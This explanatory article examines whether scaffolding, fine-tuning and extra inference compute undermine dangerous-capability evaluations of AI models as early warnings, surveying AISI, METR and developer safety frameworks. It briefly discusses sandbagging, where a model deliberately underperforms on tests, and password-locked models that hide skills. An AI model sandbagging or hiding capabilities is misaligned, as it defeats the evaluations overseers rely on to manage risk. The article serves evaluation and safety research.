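# Whether scaffolding and post-training enhancements undermine capability evaluations as early warnings

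## Testing AI models for early signs of danger

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. Developers of the most advanced models and outside evaluators test for skills that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. They hope to get enough warning of a dangerous skill to tighten security, restrict access or hold back a release. But a model is seldom used exactly as it was tested. Its developer, a customer or someone who has downloaded it may later connect it to tools, add software that lets it work alone for hours, train it a little further or give it more computing power. It may then do things that it did not do in the test. Researchers disagree about whether such additions defeat the purpose of testing early.

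*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by 21 people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, sets out a general plan for testing AI models for early signs of danger. By then, the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release to see whether they could spread copies of themselves. The paper distinguishes tests of whether a model is able to cause extreme harm from tests of whether it tends to, which it calls alignment evaluations. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, manipulation, weapons acquisition and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. It proposes treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that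 somebody misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to inform decisions about training, release and security. Before a large training run, a developer can test weaker models, including earlier generations and the experimental models it builds while developing the new one. During the run, it can test the new model at regular intervals. A worrying result is a reason to pause, change the training method or settle for a smaller model. The tests need a wide range of difficulty so that researchers can see scores rise towards a danger threshold.

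### Precursor skills

Evaluators mostly test precursor skills, which they expect to appear before a dangerous capability or which that capability requires. They do this partly for safety. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since November 2023, pointed out in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that testing a model's capacity for large-scale harm would itself be dangerous. Testers may have to use stand-in tasks, and must then work with experts in the field to check that those tasks are appropriate. Evaluators also test precursor skills because a test that a model passes only once it can do the harm gives no advance warning.

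AISI now uses "precursors" as a category in its results, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, defines them as "skills upstream of hazardous capabilities". AISI tests for precursors to self-replication because a model that could copy itself across the internet without human help would be hard to switch off. The tests are simplified versions of the steps a model would need to take, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 such tasks, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. Those two models did best at the early steps, getting money and computing power, and struggled with the later ones, installing a copy on new machines and keeping it there.

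This is roughly the pattern evaluators hope to see, with scores on the component tasks rising while models cannot yet complete the whole chain. AISI cautions that success on a simplified task does not guarantee success on the real one. Evaluators interpreting a precursor score therefore also need to judge how far the tested skill is from the harmful one.

### From a score to a protective measure

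Evaluation scores help protect people only if someone has decided beforehand what should follow from them. AISI described capability thresholds as testable capabilities that "should trigger certain actions to mitigate risk", and aimed to decide in advance which results would count as crossing one. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is similar. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), companies that sign describe in advance the measures they would need at each tier of risk. They also run lighter tests at set trigger points, which they may define by elapsed time, training compute or a change in who can use the model.

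Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) first defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without protective measures may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One concerns helping people with low to medium resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Google then sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Once a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the critical level, with internal and outside experts as needed, and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on security, such as preventing theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and on controls over its use, such as monitoring.

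Google calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level a safety buffer. If progress speeds up and the buffer looks too thin, Google may test more often or adjust the threshold. If a model reaches the alert threshold but proves to be far from the critical level, Google may simply update the threshold. When Google DeepMind (2024) presented the first version of the framework, it promised to run the tests "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold [the critical level] is reached".

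### What can change after the test

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model's performance after its initial training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted them into five kinds, which overlap in practice:

- Tools: a developer teaches a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar.
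- Prompting: a user asks the model to work through a problem step by step before it answers.
- Scaffolding: a program has the model hand parts of a task to copies of itself, keep notes and try again after a mistake.
- Solution choice: the model produces a hundred answers to a mathematics problem, and a second model, trained to rate them, picks one.
- Data: researchers train a language model further on scientific papers whose mathematical notation they have taken care to preserve.

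Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a comparatively small amount of data, as in the first and last of these examples. A scaffold is any software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes, split up tasks or act in a loop, choosing each step based on the last result. A model that works through a task in this way is called an agent.

A gain of ten points on one test may mean more than ten points on another, so researchers sometimes express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG). This is the factor by which training compute, the computation used to train the model, would have to increase to produce the same improvement. For example, if giving a model a search engine improves its performance as much as training it with five times the compute would, the search engine has a CEG of 5.

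A model can also do better without any new technique if it is allowed more computation per task. Evaluators call this allowance the inference budget and usually count it in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An agent can use a larger budget for one long attempt, with time to find and fix its mistakes, or for many short attempts, any of which may succeed. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured the effect on cybersecurity by estimating the longest tasks, in hours of human work, that the leading models could complete 80% of the time. This length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI concluded that capability is better shown as a curve over the budget than as one number. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

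### Two reasons why a score can be too low

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get the best performance a model can give. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) lists techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, choosing among several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise one another's work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires signatories to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" and to match what likely misusers could achieve. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation would reach.

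Sometimes a better technique already exists but the evaluator has not used it. AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate models' maximum capabilities, because it often has no access to fine-tuning, does not push the inference budget to its maximum and does not always build a scaffold to suit the model. It also has limited time. In 2024 it planned on a few days for a light round of automated tests and several weeks for the most thorough kind. People with a strong motive may be more patient. Google says that other actors may work much harder to draw out a model's capabilities than a company does in its risk assessment, so the company's tests should err on the side of caution.

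In other cases, nobody has discovered the better technique when a model is tested. Shevlane and colleagues gave the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could raise its performance considerably. A model may also gain capabilities from later AI systems that it can use as tools. AISI therefore counts the release of a new agent framework, or the discovery of a new way to elicit capabilities, among the events that may call for retesting an old model.

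More time, skill and access will shrink a gap that comes from unused techniques, but they do little about techniques that nobody has invented yet. For those, evaluators can only leave a safety margin or test again later. More elicitation can also make a result less accurate. If evaluators tune a scaffold on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the score comes out too high, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

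A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. This problem would exist even if no one ever enhanced the model. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for models openly reasoning about doing this and found none, though it could not rule out sandbagging that its monitors miss.

### The condition for a timely warning

Three quantities, measured on the same scale, determine whether a warning comes in time. The danger level, D, is the score at which harm becomes possible. The alarm level, A, is the score at which developers act. The reachable gain, G, is the most that enhancements can add to the same model's score before the next test.

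Suppose that a model scores below A. Its developer takes no special measures, and before the next test enhancements can raise the model's score by as much as G. The warning system works only if no model that slips under the alarm can be at D by then. The hardest case is a model that scores just short of A, which enhancements can lift to just short of A + G. So A + G must be no greater than D, or

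A ≤ D − G.

Put differently, the safety margin, which is the distance D − A, has to be at least as large as the reachable gain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that harm becomes possible at a score of 60 and a developer acts at an alarm threshold of 50, which leaves a margin of 10. A model scores 38, so it doesn't trigger the alarm. If G is 8, enhancements can raise the model's score to 46, still well below the danger level. The condition also holds, since 50 is less than 60 − 8 = 52, so enhancements couldn't have made any other model that scored under 50 dangerous either. If G is 25, enhancements can raise the same model's score to 63, past the danger level, without triggering the alarm. To prevent this, the developer would have had to set the threshold at 60 − 25 = 35 or lower, and the original score of 38 would then have triggered the alarm.

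With G at an intermediate value of 15, the model reaches 53 and does no harm. The condition still fails, because the developer should have set the alarm at 45. The developer avoided harm by luck, since a model that scored 47 would not have triggered the alarm and could have reached 62.

G depends on the time between tests, so frequent retesting can replace some of the margin. This doesn't work if the developer has published the model's weights. Users can then remove the safeguards cheaply, as AISI notes, and the developer cannot patch copies it doesn't host. The developer also cannot recall the model if the next test shows danger, so the margin at release has to cover any enhancements that anyone may add later.

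Real frameworks are also more complicated than three numbers. Google may base an alert threshold partly on expert opinion, and its buffer has to cover newer versions of a model as well as additions to the old one.

Enhancements can therefore raise scores without undermining early warning. If evaluators knew that G was 25, they would set the alarm at 35. If they do not know G, they cannot tell whether an alarm level is low enough. A very large G is also a problem. With a reachable gain of 55 in the example, they would have to set the alarm at 5, and almost every model would set it off, including many that could never do any damage. Developers would then have to protect all their models as if they were dangerous or get used to ignoring the alarm.

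Some think enhancements defeat the warning because they are too cheap, too varied and too hard to foresee for any useful alarm level to meet the condition. Others think the warning survives because evaluators can meet the condition by eliciting capabilities thoroughly, leaving a safety margin and retesting often. This is consistent with the approach of METR (2024), a non-profit evaluator that offered its own test protocol "only as a conservative early warning".

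## The case that tests understate what a model can be made to do

The case against relying on early tests is that enhancements can improve a model's performance a great deal. They cost little, so many people can make them, and people keep inventing new ones after a test is over. A score therefore shows the least a model can do, and a low score does not prove that the model is safe. Researchers have documented large gains on some tasks, but the evidence is more mixed on who can achieve them and how many are still to come.

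### Enhancements can raise scores a great deal

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, which tests whether language models can find and exploit software security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on its buffer overflow tasks, in which an attacker feeds a program more data than it has set aside memory for. Meta's researchers concluded that language models were not yet likely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. That June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, gave the same model the same tasks. It scored 0.71 with one attempt at each task and 1.00 with ten.

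Meta's prompt showed the model a program's source code and required an answer with no reasoning. Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Naptime that let the model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. The model could take up to 16 steps per attempt, and the scaffold automatically checked whether the attempt had succeeded. Extra attempts alone would not have closed the gap, since GPT-4 Turbo with Meta's prompt reached only 0.20 after 20 attempts.

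The scaffold helped a weaker model much less. After 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 with Naptime and 0.19 without it. On a harder set of tasks, in which the model had to crash a program, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.76 with 20 attempts. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut from the tasks, it scored only 0.55. They also stressed that such exercises leave out much of a security researcher's work, such as finding the right place to look in a large system.

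To put many enhancements on one scale, Davidson and colleagues converted the results of other people's experiments into compute-equivalent gains. They calculate the CEG in four steps:

1. Measure the performance, p, of a model trained with compute C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute, C′, that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
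4. Divide C′ by C.

The method assumes that developers train every model as efficiently as possible, so that C is the least compute that gives performance p. Davidson and colleagues often lacked the data to estimate C′. But if a small model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it, the CEG was at least the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's.

Toolformer, for example, is a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on mathematics benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) was more than 20. An evaluator who tested Toolformer's arithmetic without the calculator would have found a real weakness that a simple tool could fix. Toolformer could also use a translation system, but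 it showed no significant improvement at translation.

In other cases Davidson and colleagues had to estimate the CEG from a trend. One experiment concerned a verifier, a second model that picks the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. Its developers had at first trained it only on whether each solution's final answer was right. When people marked every step of the reasoning instead, the score rose by about 8 percentage points. For comparison, a model trained with 200 times as much compute raised the score from 52% to 72%, a gain of 20 points. Davidson and colleagues assumed that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. Since 8 points is 8/20 of the larger gain, the equivalent increase in compute is

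200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

Under the same assumption, an enhancement with a CEG of 5 would add about 6 points on this test, and one with a CEG of 20 would add about 11. A safety margin of 10 points would cover the smaller gain but not the larger. It would also be too small for two enhancements with a CEG of 5 each if their effects multiplied, since together they would add about 12 points.

Most of the enhancements in the survey had a CEG above 5, and some were above 20. These are some of the estimates by Davidson and colleagues:

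| Enhancement | CEG | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of original training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 times higher |
| LATS, an agent that explores several courses of action and learns from failures | More than 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
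| A verifier that chooses among 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
| Training the verifier on marks for each step | About 8 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.001% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, more than 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in the individual figures. They ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who publish a new technique tend to choose tests and comparisons that flatter it. Some of the larger models in the comparisons also had too little training data for their size, which made the enhanced small models look better. When the team re-estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning using models that were probably better trained, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks. On an eighth, the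 larger model did worse than the smaller one, so that estimate was meaningless. The newer tasks were also less mathematical, which may explain part of the difference from the first estimate.

A high CEG can also mean that extra training compute does little for a task. The trend method gave a CEG of 1.2 million on a mathematics benchmark for one combination of cleaned data and majority voting, in which a model submits its most common answer. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates implausibly high. The CEG is also meaningless for tasks that a bare model cannot attempt, such as browsing the web. It therefore cannot measure the benefit of many agent scaffolds, which are among the enhancements that evaluators most need to understand.

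Most gains were also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combining several enhancements to the same skill would bring diminishing returns, so the CEGs could not simply be multiplied, but they found few studies that measured this. They still thought the estimates, taken together, were a sign that cheap techniques could match a ten- or hundredfold increase in training compute on some tasks.

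Reasoning training, a later technique, has had broader effects. It uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach a model to work through problems at length. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), the research group Epoch AI estimated the technique's CEG. Epoch AI fitted a curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about 9 times GPT-4o's actual training compute. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

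Epoch AI called these figures highly uncertain. Outsiders don't know for sure which base model each reasoning model was built on, and reasoning models do better partly because they spend more computation on each answer. In a comparison of two Claude models from Anthropic, training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the improvement. But the gains were unusually widespread. Only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning training is therefore better evidence than Toolformer that one technique can raise many skills at once, including skills no evaluator thought to test.

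### Many enhancements are cheap

Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning for an enhancement typically used less than 1% of the compute for the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so these shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Prompts and scaffolds need no training. Some make each use of the model about 100 times more expensive, or more, but a single user's bill is still tiny compared with the cost of training. That bill also falls over time. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. If a technique made an answer 100 times more expensive in April 2023, the same enhanced answer would have cost less than 10 times the original unenhanced price by March 2025.

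These estimates leave out labour. To train the verifier, people had to label 800,000 individual reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, tested how much an attacker could do on a very small budget. They took an open model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Coder, and a set of hacking exercises from a competition for high school students. The attacker could use no stronger model and no outside knowledge. Wei and colleagues tried five methods:

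- making more attempts at each task
- allowing more steps per attempt
- having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure
- fine-tuning the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign its scaffold

Eight hours on one advanced chip, costing less than $36, raised the success rate by more than 40% from a baseline of 58%. Rewriting the instructions worked best. Fine-tuning on only 33 successful attempts also improved performance on new tasks, but too much fine-tuning made the model's answers less varied, so extra attempts helped less.

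The baseline in this experiment was one attempt per task, while the best results counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. An attacker can retry like this to crack a stolen file, but retrying is much less useful against a website that locks the account after a few wrong passwords. There the attacker has to improve the model beforehand, which takes more computing power. Returns also diminished as Wei and colleagues allowed more attempts and steps, partly because the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

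Reasoning training is much more expensive. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with results similar to o1's, cost about $1 million. This was about 20% of the cost of training its base model, far above the 1% typical in 2023. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that OpenAI used ten times as much compute for reasoning training on o3 as on o1. Few organisations can spend this much, and a developer that does can test the new model before releasing it.

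Almost anyone can enhance a model with prompts, scaffolds and light fine-tuning, but far fewer people can carry out the most powerful kinds of further training. Enhancement depends on access as well as money. People who can use a model only through its developer's website or programming interface can build a scaffold around it, but they need the developer's permission to fine-tune it. Anyone with the weights can do both. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best model with published weights 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, so an attacker can freely modify a model about as skilled at hacking as the best closed ones were half a year earlier.

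### New enhancements can arrive after the test

Nobody knows which techniques researchers will discover next year, but new techniques have often built on earlier ones. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that researchers had improved step-by-step prompting several times, and that LATS had outperformed a series of earlier agents. Larger models also often gained more from an enhancement than smaller ones. Small versions of Toolformer, for example, struggled to learn to use tools. A technique that does little for today's models could therefore do more for their successors.

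Some enhancements leave less room for improvement than others. Davidson and colleagues thought that majority voting might be a one-time gain, because there may not be a much better way to choose among answers. They expected further progress from tools, fine-tuning data, prompts and agent designs. Reasoning training, which arrived the following year, confirmed this expectation. More recently, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the International AI Safety Report found that capability gains increasingly came from work done after a model's initial training.

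The Naptime result is weaker evidence for this part of the argument than it first appears. Researchers already knew in 2022 that language models do better when they can reason step by step, and Project Zero had been working on its scaffold since mid-2023. Meta's test understated GPT-4 Turbo's capabilities mainly because it did not use existing techniques, so more thorough elicitation could have prevented the error.

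Later training can also create an ability instead of drawing one out. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes a model more likely to do what it could already do from training that expands what it can do. With enough attempts, an evaluator might detect the first kind of ability in the original model, but cannot detect one that later training has yet to create. Knowing the type of training is not enough to tell which has happened. A model can learn new behaviour from sufficiently good examples, while reinforcement learning may only amplify behaviour the model already had.

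AI systems may also speed up the discovery of enhancements. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), one developer scored only 25% for its description of how its capability tests allow for enhancements. The reviewers commended it for considering that AI systems doing AI research could improve its models in unexpected ways, but they wanted more detail on how its tests took this into account. They also wanted it to consider that users can often improve a reasoning model just by giving it more computation.

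### A score is a lower bound

A model that completes a task has shown it can do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have an ability that evaluators haven't found the right way to bring out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. They say evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have got the best out of a model, and cite the Naptime result as an example. They add that a model with only some of the skills for a dangerous task might pick up the rest from information in its prompt.

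Developers themselves have found evaluation difficult. In *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), Anthropic reported that trivial format changes, such as writing the options as (1) instead of (A) or adding a space before the answer, could shift accuracy by about 5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. After reading the Alignment Research Center's final report on an outside audit of Anthropic's models, Anthropic's staff realised that they could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if they had known more about the audit's methods. They described getting a model to perform near its limits as "a fundamentally difficult research endeavor" and wrote that most of the expertise was inside AI companies. The post supports the claim that evaluators miss things, but it is about evaluation in general, including tests for social bias, and does not estimate how much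 scaffolds can add.

Barnett and Thiergart's objection also applies to precursor skills, which give warning only if they appear well before the dangerous capability. In some cases that order seems fairly predictable. For example, a model will probably manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden way in for attackers. But a single change, such as a better elicitation method, could bring out the precursor and the dangerous capability together. The warning would then come too late, even if evaluators had measured both perfectly the month before.

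In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to state the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them to outside experts. These include the assumptions that evaluators have elicited the model's abilities adequately, that the dangerous capability requires the precursor that evaluators test for, and that the gap between the two is large enough to give warning. A developer that could not justify its assumptions would have to stop development. The rule would be demanding, because Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can yet rigorously justify the assumption about the gap.

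Barnett and Thiergart were less pessimistic about testing for misuse by people. For this, evaluators only need to find what attackers could get a model to do. Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model and access to a version without safety training, but these disappear if someone steals or publishes the weights. Evaluators may also outperform amateurs but not the experts of a hostile state. Barnett and Thiergart considered misuse testing workable in principle, but thought it extremely likely that the tests of 2024 were missing important threats or abilities.

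An AI system that pursues harmful aims of its own poses a harder problem, because it might use abilities that no human had managed to bring out. Evaluators would need to know the true limit of the model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart suggested that elicitation might become easier if developers trained future models to act as agents, because such models would depend less on scaffolds, but they called this prediction very uncertain.

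The lower-bound argument is correct, but it doesn't show that the true level is far above the score, and an evaluator who cannot prove an upper limit may still be able to estimate one. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), for example, estimates the high scores that models built with a given amount of compute can reach after further training. These scores rose much more consistently with compute than those of models without such training, although the size of the improvement depended on the task. Evaluators can use such estimates to judge how much existing techniques tend to add, but not to rule out a new technique that adds more.

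Davidson and colleagues advised evaluators to use the best enhancements available and to treat the result as a lower bound. They also recommended that developers leave a safety buffer, for example by counting a task as passed at a lower success rate. Regulators who watched only for large training runs, they warned, would miss enhancements that take little compute. They suggested that after release, developers could monitor how customers use a model and block risky enhancements. They thought good monitoring might reduce the need both for a buffer and for trying every known enhancement during the test.

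## The case that thorough testing and a safety margin preserve the warning

Defenders of early testing accept that a low score does not prove a model safe, but they argue that evaluators can make the easy improvements themselves before scoring a model. Later enhancements will then add much less, and a safety margin can cover the rest. In the condition A ≤ D − G, thorough elicitation keeps G small enough for a useful alarm level to exist.

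METR argues that if a team at an AI developer spends a month trying to improve a model's performance and makes little headway, this is moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. It acknowledges that this inference could be wrong if the team missed a simple trick, or if general progress in building agents later makes the improvement easy.

### How much METR could add to GPT-4

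In March 2024 METR published an experiment on how much a model's performance can still improve after its developer has done its own post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training. METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, repairs to faulty servers, two easy hacking exercises, rough numerical estimates and questions that required web research. METR had not used any of these tasks to develop its agents.

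METR first ran different versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold, which let the model reason, run commands and see the results. Before any post-training, the model had a success rate of 5%. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after several rounds of post-training, reached 30%.

METR then tried to raise the June version's success rate by rewriting the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. Finally it added a reward model, a copy of GPT-4 that METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of agents' actions. At each step the agent proposed eight actions and the reward model chose one. These changes together raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

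OpenAI's post-training improved the agent about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 did. METR's own additions, which came from roughly a year of work on scaffolds, improved it about a third as much. Two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model, so a poorly chosen scaffold can also lower a score.

Both sides can cite these figures. Testing only the raw model would have underestimated the final agent by 33 points, more than most safety margins could cover, while testing the June version would have underestimated it by only 8. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to increase an agent's abilities dramatically once the model has been competently fine-tuned for this kind of work.

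METR listed reasons its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks it expected to show differences between its agents, and it kept some task families only after seeing an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo succeed at some of their tasks. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so that model could probably have done better than 5%.

Other weaknesses suggest instead that larger gains were possible. Few of the tasks tested dangerous skills, which OpenAI may have done less to improve and which may therefore still be easy to improve. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's API, and someone with the weights might have achieved much more. METR also left out obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. The lack of statistical significance doesn't show that the gain was small, since the true figure could have been zero or well above 8 points.

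### Making the easy improvements first

METR's elicitation guidelines describe how evaluators can estimate what a moderate effort would achieve without making all of that effort themselves. Like AISI, METR separates the tasks for tuning (the development set) from those for scoring (the test set). Evaluators proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. Put it in the best scaffold available, which must at least let it reason step by step, run commands and handle tasks too long to fit into its input.
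2. Run the agent on the development set, find out why it fails and sort the failures into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs. Improve the agent until no major type of failure is left, or until fixing the five most important causes only brings new ones to light.
3. Run the agent on the test set, read through the unsuccessful runs and treat each failure according to its type.
4. Look for warning signs. A much higher score on the development set suggests that the evaluators tuned the agent too closely to those tasks, and failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation.
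5. Write a report on the results, and declare that you know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that you believe the safety margin is sufficient.
6. Later, have another team try to beat the score, and compare the agent's actual performance with the forecast.

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a small fix would work on nearly all tasks | The agent refuses on ethical grounds | Repair the fault and continue, or count the task as a success |
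| Real: there is no obvious fix | The agent reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure, after a serious attempt to fix such failures on the development set |
| Trade-off: a fix for one task may cause trouble on others | The agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix what you can on the development set and count the rest as failures |

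Counting spurious failures as successes includes in the score some of the gain that enhancements could achieve. Suppose a model completes 38 of 100 tasks and fails another 9 only because it refuses to attempt them. METR's method scores it at 47, so the safety margin no longer has to cover those 9 points.

The result depends on how evaluators classify the failures. METR suggested treating a failure in the agent's behaviour as spurious if an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it, and if it keeps recurring in much the same form. An outside reviewer can check the classification by reading the test records. Evaluators can also test the whole procedure on a familiar model, or on one deliberately trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password.

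METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines. It had not confirmed experimentally that the three types of failure were distinct or behaved as expected, and it described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It also acknowledged that some enhancements might not show up in the pattern of failures, such as a technique that made a model reason better across the board. Reasoning training, which arrived later that year, was such a technique.

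### From a score to an alarm level

METR's example protocol for testing autonomous agents shows how such a score could lead to a decision. METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by the time a person needs for them. Level 0 contains tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, and the times increase fourfold at each level, up to about 256 hours at the top of level 6. Evaluators work out the average success rate at each level and add up the seven averages to get a total, L. They convert this into a "horizon" in hours:

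H = 4^L / 60.

One of METR's examples is an agent that succeeds 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time at the first five levels and never at the top two. These rates add up to 3.34, so the agent's horizon is 4^3.34 / 60, or about 1.7 hours.

The developer then adjusts the score for what further elicitation or training could add, and compares the result with thresholds it set in advance. Small gains in success rate can greatly lengthen the horizon. If better elicitation raised the agent's success rate by an average of 8 percentage points over the seven levels, L would rise by 0.56, and the horizon would grow by a factor of 4^0.56, or about 2.2, to 3.7 hours.

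METR did not think anyone could yet defend a full set of thresholds. As a very conservative starting point, it suggested that a model with a horizon below 1 hour was unlikely to create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. It thought this would hold even if the developer later trained a model with up to four times as much compute.

### What developers require

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, included numerical margins. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. A low pass mark triggers the warning at a lower level of capability and allows for people who try repeatedly. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts.

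METR chose to average success rates instead, because most of its tasks were routine steps. An autonomous agent would have to complete dozens of these in a row, and one that managed each step only 10% of the time would almost never finish. For a task like building a biological weapon, where one success may be enough, METR leaned towards giving the agent ten times the resources and letting it decide how to divide them among attempts.

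The 2023 policy also set aside 1% of compute for elicitation and called for a sixfold buffer. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped both rules in October 2024. Instead, it had to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries and estimate informally how further research would affect the results. Anthropic explained that specific methods could become outdated and that evaluation science was too immature to predict confidently what precise buffer it should require.

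At the same time, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months' worth of post-training enhancements to six. The shorter interval had forced its teams to test more often but less thoroughly. The longer interval increases G, while more thorough tests reduce it. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of the net effect in its change log.

The July 2026 version contains no numerical buffer, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It commits to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also recommends that all developers of sufficiently capable models make a strong argument that the risk is under control, including the risk from stolen or modified weights. Outsiders can judge how strong such an argument is, but they cannot check it against a number fixed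 beforehand.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has more specific rules on elicitation. Testers use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They should also fine-tune the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights. The aim is to approximate the most that a determined attacker could get the model to do. OpenAI still treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, and reassesses its evaluations when techniques change. OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but announced in August that it would revise the framework.

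Google tries to test the systems that people are likely to build with a model as well as the model alone, so it adds suitable scaffolding and inference compute. It assumes that others may try harder than its own testers, except in AI research, where it does not expect any other group to put much more effort into using its models than it does itself. For that risk, it can therefore also look at how far the models have sped up its own work. Google describes its safety buffer in words, without giving a figure for its width.

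### A margin in use

OpenAI's safety margin is mostly a rule for handling uncertainty. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* promises "appropriate safety margins" and gives the example that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

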